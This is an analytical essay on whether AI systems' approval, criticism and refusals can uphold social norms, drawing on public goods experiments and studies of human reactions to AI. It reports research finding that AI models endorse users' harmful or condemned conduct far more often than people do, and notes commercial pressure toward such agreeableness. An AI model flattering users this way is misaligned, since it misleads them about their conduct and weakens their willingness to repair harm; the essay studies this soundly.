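Suppose someone finds a wallet with $13.45 in it and tells a friend they plan to keep the cash. To use invented numbers, the finder would pay $5 to avoid the friend's contempt. If the friend also tells eight people they both know, and each one's loss of trust costs the finder $4, the whole sanction comes to $37, enough to deter even someone who feels no guilt. A chatbot has nobody to tell, so its sanction is worth perhaps $5 if the finder values its opinion as much as the friend's, and $1 if a fifth as much.

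### Membership

A friend's contempt hurts because the friend belongs to a person's reference network, the people whose opinions matter to them. A chatbot normally doesn't. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a one-sided social media feed seems to users to show that all their friends share a view, while a conversation with a chatbot gives them no information about their friends. Users may also see the chatbot as a representative of the company behind it, and people seldom pick up political attitudes from sources so unlike themselves.

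A person who criticizes someone else can be called a hypocrite in return and may have to apologize. An AI agent can produce an apology, but according to an opinion piece in Undark (2026), it cannot bear a sanction, repair the damage or truly ask forgiveness. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024) argues that it can make sense to blame an AI, but even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the AI has any standing to blame people.

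A friend who objects to someone's behavior risks a quarrel, which shows that the friend takes the matter seriously. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) note in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that care from an AI is less of a "costly signal" than care from a person, because an AI's attention isn't scarce. Its disapproval probably has the same weakness. AI is attractive as an enforcer because objecting doesn't burden it, but this may also make its criticism mean less. This matters only for social sanctions, since a speeding fine hurts just as much when an automatic camera triggers it.

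The best reply is that many people treat chatbots as confidants. Users of Replika, an AI companion app, have reported caring about it. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues cite research suggesting that robots that can talk are unusually persuasive and can influence people's moral norms. That research mostly concerns machines with bodies, so a chatbot on a phone may have less influence.

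Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that talking to a chatbot is a way of engaging with a fictional character. Fiction can move people deeply, but nobody loses friends because a character in a novel would disapprove of them. If a chatbot companion's reproach upsets a user, it is a sanction without social consequences. It may also make the user feel guilty about the act itself, and this guilt could outlast the conversation.

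### Standing to criticize

Whether people accept criticism depends partly on the critic's role. Earp and colleagues distinguish four functions that a relationship can serve: care, or meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment; transaction, or fair exchange; hierarchy, in which one person has authority over the other; and mating. People expect different combinations of these from friends, colleagues and bosses. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which these expectations predicted moral judgments. People judged refusing reasonable orders more harshly in relationships with strong norms of hierarchy, and neglecting someone's emotional needs more harshly in relationships with strong norms of care.

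The same refusal from an AI can therefore mean different things depending on the AI's role. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. If the chatbot is a math tutor, the user may accept that they were out of line and even feel embarrassed about having said too much. If it belongs to a wellness app, the user is more likely to think the product is out of line and complain to customer support.

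An adviser's standing comes from competence. Some users trust AI on facts even though they see it as a company's representative. If an AI tax adviser tells a client that a deduction is illegal, the client may drop it for fear of a fine. But the tax authority would impose that fine, and the AI has only warned the client about it. The client has much less reason to care if the AI calls the deduction greedy.

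An AI companion's standing to criticize a user would have to come from caring about that user. A close friend's reproach carries weight because the friend wants what is best for the other person and might walk away. Earp and colleagues point out that the companion's apparent concern depends on its programming, and often on payment. Reminding users of this may disappoint them, while hiding it may lead them to believe that the companion really cares. Its criticism would then carry the most weight with the users who are most mistaken about whether it cares.

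A supervisor needs authority, and authority may require an ability to take moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. Earp and colleagues compare an AI supervisor to a child who gives orders to older siblings, who may play along but have no duty to obey. They leave open whether an AI could ever have real authority, but expect that people may informally grant it to a system that proves competent. Students might come to feel obliged to hand in their homework because a skillful AI teacher told them to, and not only because a human principal backs it.

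For now, people seem reluctant to give an AI authority over a person. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults to imagine the world in ten years and rate how the parties in seven kinds of relationship should behave. Depending on the condition, the relationships were between two people or between a person and a superintelligent AI. In nearly all the relationships with an AI, participants wanted the person to have at least as much authority as the AI. Even a student, in their view, should be the equal of an AI teacher. They also often resisted applying the norms of care between friends or partners to an AI. These answers show what people consider proper in an imagined future, and people may still react to an actual rebuke from an AI in ways they would not endorse.

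An AI may have more success citing a group's rules than speaking as a friend. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had 31 people play a team member asking a robot for help with misconduct that ranged from getting a teammate's payment code to a harmless prank. Participants found direct and formal replies, including one that apologized and reminded the player how the team behaves, more appropriate and more effective than vague or chummy ones, including one that called the player "friend". However, rating a reply as effective is different from giving up a plan to cheat because of it.

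### Reputation and withheld benefits

People can punish someone by telling others, or by withholding friendship, trade or marriage. Hamilton feared that the public would stop listening to him, and the Chinese families Mackie describes feared that nobody would marry their daughters. A chatbot in a private conversation cannot threaten anyone with either loss.

Privacy also affects what users reveal. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to discuss shameful or taboo subjects with an AI than with a human therapist. Users may therefore tell a chatbot about breaches they would not admit to any person, but only because they expect no consequences. Suppose users admit 90% of their breaches to a chatbot and would pay $1 each time to avoid its criticism. The expected sanction per breach is $0.90. If the developer began to report breaches, with consequences users would pay $50 to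 avoid, they might admit only 1% of their breaches, and the expected sanction would fall to $0.50.

One reply to the skeptic is that a refusal denies the user a service even if nobody else hears of it. A refusal can also express disapproval, depending on the reason given. In an example from Hanson and colleagues, someone asks a robot to fetch a coworker's backpack in order to break into the laptop inside. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it may imply that the request was otherwise fine. Hanson and colleagues had people choose between replies to commands that were both wrong and difficult for the robot, such as throwing hot coffee at someone. They concluded that robots should consistently give the moral reason when they refuse.

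A stronger answer is that many AI systems don't operate in private and can impose consequences that clearly count as sanctions. A company's AI can delay an expense claim, a school's can report suspected cheating, and a platform's can suspend an account. These systems often observe people's conduct directly, so users can't avoid the consequences by not telling the AI what they did.

The skeptic can still say that the power behind these sanctions belongs to the institution. The AI raises the probability of a sanction (p) by noticing more, but the sanction's severity (s) comes from the employer's control over pay. If managers stopped acting on the AI's reports and took away its power to block payments, employees would again face only words. Such systems show that AI can make an institution's sanctions more certain, but not whether its approval or criticism influences people without the institution's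 backing.

### Going elsewhere

A chatbot user can escape criticism by opening another app, whereas someone criticized by neighbors may have to move away. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, and many wondered why the person had not shut it down and tried an alternative. One said, "I would have actually gone to another model". Others blamed the programmer or developer, and a user who sees an AI's rebuke as a product defect has no reason to feel ashamed.

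The people who most need criticism are also the most likely to leave. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users are inclined to break a norm, and the assistant's criticism would deter half of those who hear it. If all 100 stay, the criticism deters 50. If 80 of them switch to a more agreeable assistant, it deters 10. The developer might see very few breaches among the remaining users and conclude that the criticism was working.

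Users have fewer alternatives if the major companies adopt similar policies. Leaving is also harder for users who have told one assistant a lot about themselves or grown attached to it. A user who leaves has still heard the first criticism, which may be enough if it contained an argument they had not considered.

But people can sometimes avoid an AI's disapproval or refusal even when companies have similar policies. Earp and colleagues describe how people can increasingly run capable models on their own computers and adjust them without a company's involvement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* favors a variety of AI systems so that people can choose ones that suit their identity or task. This variety protects minorities from having one company's standards imposed on them, but it also makes any particular standard easier to avoid.

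### Commercial incentives

Earp and colleagues compare the relationship between a user, an AI and its provider to that between a child, a nanny and the parents. Parents hire a nanny partly to discipline the child, but the person a personal AI assistant might need to discipline is often also its customer.

The provider gains from continued use, so it has a reason to make the assistant agreeable, which may encourage sycophancy. *A theory of appropriateness* gives the example of a man who began exchanging racist memes with a friend as a joke and within six months had come to mean them, before allegedly committing an act of violence. A companion chatbot that mirrored its user could have taken the friend's place. If it didn't object, the user might learn that such remarks were acceptable. The paper recommends that companions lightly sanction their users in such cases, for instance by saying that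 a remark may hurt others, but acknowledges a "compelling business logic" for mirroring them.

Companies also have reasons to displease users. A chatbot's words can look like its developer's own, unlike users' posts on a social media platform, so the developer may impose stricter standards to avoid scandal. These standards may not match the norms that matter to a community. A chatbot might refuse to write a crude joke but help a user draft excuses for not repaying a friend.

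The incentive changes when someone other than the user pays for the AI. An employer that buys an AI to check expense claims wants it to object to false ones. The skeptic's argument is therefore much stronger for personal assistants and companions than for systems that institutions buy to supervise people. But an employer's interests may differ from the public's, and the same system could discourage employees from reporting safety problems.

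### Changing the standard in one update

A social norm depends on what people expect of each other, whereas a developer's policy determines an assistant's standards. Replika's companions used to reciprocate sexual advances but stopped after an update, which distressed many users. The companions' behavior changed without any user having to reconsider what was appropriate.

A developer can drop a standard just as suddenly. If 20 colleagues in an office object to unwashed cups, they may stop objecting one at a time, which gives the others a chance to react. If an AI assistant makes all the objections, a single update can end them at once. Few people might then be willing to take over, as in the norms game with the automated observer.

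The Replika case also supports the reply, since the update would not have distressed users if the companion's reactions had meant nothing to them. Human norms change too, although usually more slowly. Doctors once made most medical decisions themselves, but over several decades they have moved toward making them with patients. A law's penalties are real while it is in force, even though a government can repeal it overnight. The fact that an AI can be changed is therefore a reason to doubt that a norm it supports will last, but it doesn't show that the AI's present reactions are too weak to matter.

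Developers also don't set policy alone. Yasseri and colleagues point out that user feedback, organizational practices, regulation and retraining all modify AI systems. If a standard remains in place for years, people may come to expect it of each other and object to breaches themselves. The standard could then survive an update to the AI, because human reactions would have replaced the AI's.

### The facts in dispute

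Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions:

1. Does approval or criticism that costs nothing to give change behavior even between people? If it rarely does, an AI's words are unlikely to do more, and the case for AI enforcement has to rest on refusals and institutional penalties.

2. Does it still work when people know that it comes from a machine? The membership argument predicts that the effect will shrink sharply. If users treat chatbots as confidants, it should shrink much less.

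3. What do AI systems in fact approve and refuse? An assistant could enforce a norm only by objecting to breaches reliably. Commercial pressure would instead lead it to side with its users, except where that might embarrass the developer.

4. What remains after the AI's reactions stop? If they worked only as sanctions, compliance should fall soon after users notice the change. If they changed what users value, it should fall more slowly, and it may not fall at all where people have begun to enforce the norm among themselves.

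## How far costless approval works between people, and what is left when it stops

To find out whether approval and criticism change behavior when they cost nothing to give, economists have added them to the public goods game. In the usual version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared account. Every player then gets 0.4 tokens for each token in the account, whoever put it there. If x₁ to x₄ are the four contributions, player i earns

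20 − xᵢ + 0.4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Each token in the account is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but 0.4 to the player who contributed it. Each of the four players earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs earns 44. In the compliance condition, a player who keeps everything gains c = 12 whatever the others do, and loses no coordination benefit. A player will therefore contribute everything only if guilt and the expected sanction are together worth at least 12 tokens.

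### How contributions decline without punishment

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports an experiment in which 112 students played a public goods game for ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Some students stayed in the same group, while the rest joined a new, randomly chosen group each round. Without punishment, students in fixed groups contributed 7.5 tokens on average and those in changing groups 3.7. Both groups' contributions declined over these rounds, and in the last one 53% of students in fixed groups and 75% of those in changing groups contributed nothing.

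Fehr and Gächter cite a review of 12 other experiments that show the same decline. Players began by contributing about half of their tokens, but at the end 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing. A likely reason is that many people are willing to contribute only as long as others do. Without punishment, they can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also discourages the other contributors.

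When students could punish each other, final-round contributions averaged 18.2 tokens in fixed groups and 12.3 among strangers. In the sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as students could no longer punish each other.

Some of the decline in contributions without punishment may have nothing to do with norms. In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) point out that a selfish player's best choice is to contribute nothing, so a confused player can only err by contributing too much. Contributions would then fall as players came to understand the game. The paper cites one experiment that found both confusion and deliberate contributions. The players also start without an established norm, so the decline is a poor measure of how fast people abandon a norm they have followed for years.

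### How harsh a punishment has to be

*A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) measured how severe punishment must be to stop the decline. The 120 participants at the University of London played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In four of the five versions of the game, players could buy punishment points for 1 token each, and each point took between 1 and 4 tokens from its target, depending on the version.

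| Tokens taken by each punishment point | Average contribution | Trend over the ten rounds | Players contributing nothing in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment possible | 4.7 | Falls | 79% |
| 1 | 8.1 | Falls | 40% |
| 2 | 11.8 | Roughly steady | 23% |
| 3 | 15.9 | Rises | 2% |
| 4 | 17.0 | Rises | 6% |

Punishment that removed only 1 token from the target per point raised contributions but did not stop them from falling. The payoffs help explain why. A complete free rider gains 12 tokens, so the other three players have to buy 12 points between them to cancel that gain. If each point removes 4 tokens, they need only three points, or one each. Groups with the weakest punishment ended up slightly poorer than groups with none.

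This threshold depends on how much a punisher can take away for each token spent, so it doesn't apply directly to free reactions. People could make up for a mild free reaction by repeating it, or several people could react at once.

### Disapproval that costs nothing

Masclet and colleagues tested reactions that cost neither the sender nor the recipient any money. Students at Purdue University in the United States and in Lyon, France, played three blocks of ten rounds in groups of four. In the middle block, players saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to 10 points. In some sessions, each point fined the recipient 10% of their earnings for the round and also cost the sender money. In the other sessions, the points only expressed disapproval, from 0 (least) to 10 (most).

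In fixed groups, disapproval points raised the average contribution from 6.55 tokens in the first block to 8.97 in the second, while fines raised it from 6.03 to 11.14. The two worked about equally well for the first five rounds, but fines worked better after that. Disapproval also raised groups' earnings immediately, whereas with fines, players at first lost more money than they gained from higher contributions.

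It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the points. Contributions usually decline over time, so without points they would probably have been lower in the second block than in the first. But players often contribute more when a game restarts, and no group played all three blocks without points.

Disapproval did much less among strangers. When players joined new groups every round and could express disapproval, contributions averaged only 4.97 tokens. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people find disapproval unpleasant and, in a fixed group, also take it as a sign that the sender may contribute less next time. Strangers could ignore that sign because they would not meet the sender in the next round. Strangers played without disapproval points only in the last block, after ten rounds with points, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of disapproval from the usual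 decline in contributions over time. Fehr and Gächter's strangers contributed 3.7 tokens without punishment, which suggests that any effect was small.

Some strangers do seem to have minded disapproval. Among players who had contributed less than their group's average, those who received more disapproval raised their contributions more in the next round, even after allowing for how little they had contributed. Masclet and colleagues call it a conjecture that disapproval caused the increases, since something else that varies with disapproval might explain them.

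On average, players raised their contributions only after receiving more than 15 of the 30 possible disapproval points, which is more than any one person could give. With fines, a single point was enough. Masclet and colleagues think that people may ignore disapproval unless several others seem to agree. Another possibility is that players took a total below 15 to mean that their contribution was acceptable, because 15 points is an average of 5 from each of the other three players, which is the middle of the scale. A lone critic will achieve little if people need to see agreement, but one harsh critic might be enough if players were only judging by the scale and nobody else is there to give a milder rating.

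Players who contributed little sometimes fined those who contributed more, and high contributors tended to give less after others fined them. Masclet and colleagues did not find these patterns with free disapproval points.

In the last block, players could no longer give points. Contributions fell in all 23 groups that had stayed together, and groups that had used disapproval now contributed about as much as groups that had used fines. Some of the fall was probably the usual decline over time, although the restart should have pushed contributions up.

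### Approval, disapproval and what remains afterwards

*Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) compared criticism with praise. Its 200 students in Strasbourg played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. In a fifth of the groups, players could only contribute. In the others, they could also give each group member up to 10 points in each of the first 15 rounds. Depending on the group, a point took 1 token from the recipient, gave the recipient 1 token, only expressed disapproval, or only expressed approval. Points that moved money cost the sender a quarter of a token, and the others were free. Everyone knew from the start that the points would end after round 15.

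| What players could give in rounds 1–15 | Average contribution, rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Disapproval points | 12.9 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Approval points | 15.1 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Fines | 15.1 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Money rewards | 12.8 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

While they lasted, approval points raised contributions as much as fines did, and more than disapproval or money did. Even disapproval kept contributions higher than the two weakest kinds of punishment had in London, though that experiment used different students and a game of a different length. So people who know each other only as numbers on a screen can influence each other considerably without giving or taking any money.

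Lefebvre and Stenger conclude in their summary that the effects of rewards last much longer than those of sanctions. Their figures support this for points that had no monetary effect. In rounds 16–30, groups that had used approval points contributed 5.2 tokens more than groups that never had points, while groups that had used disapproval points contributed 2.1 more. But the paper's detailed results also state that contributions stayed highest after fines, and the gap between fines and approval widened toward the end.

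Players who had received many approval points tended to contribute more after the points ended, but only if they had already been contributing a lot. Lefebvre and Stenger describe this as delayed reciprocity, as if players were repaying earlier praise.

The apparent lasting effect may also come partly from players treating the end of approval as the start of a new game. In the three five-round blocks after approval ended, contributions averaged 11.2, 8.4 and 5.0 tokens. Groups that never had points averaged much the same in their first three blocks, at 9.9, 6.8 and 5.1. Lefebvre and Stenger accept that ending the points may have acted as a restart, and that their design can't separate this from a true lasting effect. Groups that lost disapproval did worse than groups starting fresh, averaging 7.5, 4.4 and 3.5.

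Knowing when the game would end may have mattered too. In an extra test with money rewards, 20 students did not know how many rounds remained after the rewards stopped. Their contributions in those rounds were no longer significantly higher than those of groups that had never had points.

### A recommendation on the screen

In both experiments, the approval or disapproval came from other players. Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, also tested a message that didn't come from a player, which makes it the closest of these incentives to advice from a machine. The message said it would be best for players and their group if everyone contributed 20 tokens. It appeared in red inside a blinking frame before each decision, and players had to click a button to acknowledge it. The message was the same whatever anyone had done, so it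 was not a sanction and could only change what players wanted to do or what they expected of each other.

The 120 students, again in Strasbourg, first played five rounds without any incentive, then ten rounds with the recommendation, approval points or fines, and finally 15 rounds without any of these.

| Incentive in rounds 6–15 | Average contribution before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 5.0 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
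| Approval points | 5.4 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| Fines | 5.4 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

The recommendation raised contributions about 70% as much as approval points did, and 40% as much as fines did. So an impersonal message can change behavior even when nobody checks whether people follow it. But the students knew researchers were running the game and may have wanted to please them, as Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge. The message may also have misled some players, because someone who expects the others to contribute earns most by contributing nothing.

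Once the recommendation stopped, contributions returned almost exactly to their earlier level. Nakagawa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it had a lasting effect, and a stronger one than approval or fines. In their statistical model, they assume that contributions would otherwise have kept declining from round to round, so they count a return to the earlier level as an improvement. The assumption is plausible, since contributions had already dropped to 15% of players' tokens by the fifth round, and in the earlier Strasbourg experiment, groups that never had an incentive contributed only 3.0 tokens in rounds 16–30. But the students who saw the recommendation had been through two restarts by then, and no students in Nakagawa and colleagues' experiment played without an incentive throughout.

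The recommendation may have had its most lasting effect on the least cooperative players. Before the main game, Nakagawa and colleagues asked each student how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. They classed students who would contribute next to nothing whatever the others gave as free riders. With the recommendation, free riders raised their contributions from 1.7 tokens to 5.9, and they still contributed 5.0 after it stopped. Students whose answers closely followed what others gave rose from 6.9 tokens to 11.2, then fell to 6.0. The free riders may have learned from the message that everyone could gain by cooperating, and remembered this after it stopped. However, only seven of the students who saw the recommendation were free riders, so a few individuals could account for this result.

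Approval points were much less effective than fines this time, although they had matched them in the earlier experiment. The reason may be that players in the earlier experiment had approval points from the first round, when contributions are usually still high, whereas here they got them after cooperation had largely broken down. Approval may be better at maintaining a norm than at restoring it, because players who have stopped contributing give each other little to approve of, while a fine can still make free riding unprofitable.

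### Temporary incentives in other settings

These experiments lasted less than two hours, and evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Studies reviewed by Lefebvre and Stenger found that households in the United States and Brazil kept using less electricity after temporary conservation programs ended, although the effect shrank. Paying people to exercise at a gym can also create a habit. But many programs that pay landowners to protect nature have no effect after the payments stop.

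Moral appeals seem to wear off even while they continue. Repeated appeals to save energy quickly lost their effect in one of the studies, and messages about social norms influenced household water use less and less over time. Nakagawa and colleagues suspect that their students also grew tired of seeing a message before every decision. They cite an earlier experiment in which an appeal to people's goodwill, shown only every fourth round, worked better than punishment.

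How much of a norm remains after approval stops should also depend on whether people gain by breaking it. In one type of teamwork game, everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody gains by slacking once the others work hard. Working hard is then a convention and should outlast the incentive that established it. Lefebvre and Stenger cite one experiment in which it largely did and another in which effort fell back to its earlier level. But people do gain by breaking a norm of contributing to a public good. Nakagawa and colleagues describe an experiment in which contributions dropped after temporary payments ended, falling below those of groups that had never been paid.

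### Cooperation across 360 versions of the game

Most of these results come from students in silent groups of four. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested a much wider range of conditions. They recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of the game, with 2 to 20 players and 1 to 30 rounds. The versions differed in 14 ways, including whether players could chat, reward each other or see each other's earnings.

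In the first wave of games, people contributed 73% of their money on average when they could not punish each other, and 80% when they could. A second wave with new versions of the game gave almost the same result, 74% and 82%. By comparison, Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed about 37% of their tokens without punishment, and the London groups about 23%. The 73% average is hard to reconcile with a general claim that cooperation collapses without punishment. Such a collapse may be typical only of games where anonymous players cannot talk to each other and have to actively give up money.

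But the 73% is an average over all rounds, which can hide a decline. If contributions in a ten-round game fell steadily from 90% to 56%, the average would still be 73%. Some of the games were also too short for cooperation to decline much.

Players could also react to each other in some of the games without punishment. In some they could pay to reward each other, and in some they could chat, which let them praise contributors and scold free riders. In others, the money started in the shared account and players had to withdraw it, so those who did nothing contributed everything. The experiment therefore shows that cooperation can do well without fines, but not that it does well without any social reaction.

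Punishment did not reliably make groups better off either. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everyone contributes everything). On average, punishment lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, because people lost more through punishing each other than they gained from higher contributions. In the second wave, the effect ranged from a 44% fall in one version of the game to a 29% rise in another.

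Whether players could communicate was by far the best predictor of how well punishment worked. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled this variable in their statistical model, the model's prediction errors grew by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could chat. The researchers suggest that talking lets a group agree on how much to contribute and whom to punish, which would reduce arbitrary punishment and revenge, but they did not test this directly.

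Communication also helps without punishment. Masclet and colleagues cite experiments in which people contributed more if they could talk before each round. Talking lets people make promises and learn what others expect, so it can increase guilt as well as the expected sanction. It can also establish a new norm. In one game run by Alsobay and colleagues, 15 players agreed over chat to spend all their coins on rewarding each other every round. They earned far more than they could have by contributing everything to the shared account, although each could have saved money by keeping their coins. The researchers excluded the game from their analysis as an outlier.

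## How people respond to praise and criticism from AI

In public goods games, free approval from other players raised contributions while it lasted. AI approval could support a norm in the same way only if AI systems approved of people who follow it and criticized those who break it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 AI models react when users describe their conduct, then measured how such reactions affect people.

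### How often AI systems side with the user

Cheng and colleagues used 11,587 messages. 3,027 were ordinary requests for personal advice, and 6,560 described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The other 2,000 were posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the vote went against the writer. They calculated how often the models endorsed the user's conduct, excluding replies that took no clear side.

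The models endorsed 51% of the conduct that Reddit users had condemned and 47% of the harmful acts. In the ordinary requests, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the paper puts the models' rate 48% higher. Overall, it reports that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase over the Reddit voters' rate of zero would be undefined. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests.

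The Reddit result partly reflects how the researchers chose the posts. Voters had condemned every writer, so a model could err only by endorsing one, and a model that answered at random would have endorsed half of them. The ordinary requests don't have this problem, and the gap there was about as large. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current assistants may behave differently.

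Reactions like these hardly punish anyone. Suppose a user values an AI's approval at $1 and would pay $1 to avoid its criticism. If the AI endorses 51% of norm breaches and criticizes the other 49%, the user gains an average of 2 cents by describing a breach to it.

### What AI approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing or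 changing their behavior.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, after approval rather than criticism | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people, some of whom thought a person had replied | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Own conflict, 800 people | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

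Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The effects were smallest in the experiment on real conflicts, probably because people already had firm views about them, but that experiment was also the closest to how people normally use a chatbot.

AI approval therefore influences people, but often leads them away from the norm. It reduces the guilt term in the compliance condition. The colleague would pay $12 to avoid feeling guilty about skipping the washing-up, and skipping it saves effort worth $10. If an assistant's reassurance reduced that guilt by a fifth, to $9.60, the colleague would stop washing up.

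The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than from approval making them less willing. This would count against the skeptics, since it would show that an AI's criticism can bring people back toward a norm. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after the exchange, not whether they later apologized.

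The second experiment tested whether people respond differently when they believe a reply comes from a machine. All participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written theirs. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, yet the label had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to apologize. If the skeptics' membership argument were right, the replies labeled as AI should have had much less influence. However, the supposed human was a stranger, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI can influence people as much as a friend can.

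A warm, humanlike tone didn't change people's judgments. Approval had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective, and participants often called the AI "objective" or "fair" when it was only agreeing with them. AI may therefore influence people more by seeming impartial than by seeming friendly. Replies that took the user's side were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be another reason they made people less willing to apologize.

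Participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser after receiving them. A developer that trains its assistant on such ratings will therefore tend to make it more approving, even if nobody intends to weaken a norm.

### Criticism from a machine and from a manager

People may take advice from an AI without feeling ashamed when it criticizes them. In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 265 full-time employees in China to read about a worker who had failed to meet expectations and was criticized by either a manager or an AI evaluation system. Participants rated how the worker would feel on a scale from 1 to 5. Shame ratings averaged 3.57 for the manager's criticism and 2.88 for the AI's. Anger ratings averaged 2.05 for the manager's criticism and 2.25 for the AI's.

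The difference in shame is large, at about 0.9 standard deviations, while the difference in anger is less than 0.3. (The effect sizes printed in the paper, 0.78 and 0.76, are actually the pooled standard deviations.) Participants still expected the AI's criticism to cause about 73% as much shame as the manager's, measured from the bottom of the scale. That is much more than the one-fifth assumed for an unpersuasive chatbot in the wallet example, though ratings don't convert neatly into money. Because Chen Yu's employer used the AI, part of the shame may come from what the company could do next. Participants were also predicting a fictional worker's feelings, which may differ from what they would feel themselves.

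Liao and colleagues also surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Those who reported more criticism from their managers felt more shame and made more effort to improve their skills. Those who reported more criticism from AI felt more anger and did more to reduce the demands of their work. If these links are causal, an AI's criticism could lead people to avoid evaluation instead of meeting the standard. But among employees who were relatively comfortable with algorithms, the researchers found no sign that anger linked AI criticism to efforts to reduce work demands.

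The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment. Its main tests linked managers' criticism only to shame and AI criticism only to anger, so they don't compare the two sources directly. The correlations between emotions and work behavior were also suspiciously high, at 0.86 and 0.88. Employees reported both in a questionnaire and may have tried to give consistent answers.

### Guilt when a machine replaces a person

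A machine can also weaken guilt without expressing approval. In one experiment, 303 people imagined discovering, after they left a store, that they had paid $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. The store had a cashier, an AI checkout or an ordinary self-checkout machine, depending on the group. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they intended to report the mistake and how guilty they would feel if they didn't.

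| Checkout | Intention to report the mistake | Expected guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 5.60 | 5.52 |
| AI checkout | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Self-checkout machine | 4.48 | 4.83 |

The store loses the same $15.21 in each case. Participants thought the store was about equally likely to notice the error in all three, so fear of getting caught doesn't explain the pattern. In the compliance condition, guilt (g) falls while the perceived chance of detection (p) stays the same. A store that replaces its cashiers may therefore lose some of the customer honesty it had without enforcement. But the differences in guilt were modest, and people may act differently when real money is involved.

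People may also try less hard when a machine grades them. In one experiment, people wrote worse picture captions when an AI rather than a person was going to judge them. Caption quality was 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for how much they wrote. The share who used outside tools rose from about 10% to 20%.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in two-player games with 3,552 people, who became less fair, less trustworthy and less cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. But in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people cooperated with "fair" AI agents about as much as with other people.

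### Why people take embarrassing problems to AI

People may choose an AI adviser to feel less shame. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having large credit card debts. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human adviser if the cause was unavoidable medical bills, but not if it was frivolous spending. In another experiment, with 744 people, describing the AI as highly competent made people more likely to choose it. People therefore seem to weigh an adviser's expertise against the risk of being judged.

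So and colleagues also asked people to describe an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and paid them more if they disclosed more. Among people who wrote to a human adviser, 33% tried to justify their behavior, compared with 15% of those who wrote to an AI. People have less reason to make excuses if they don't expect blame.

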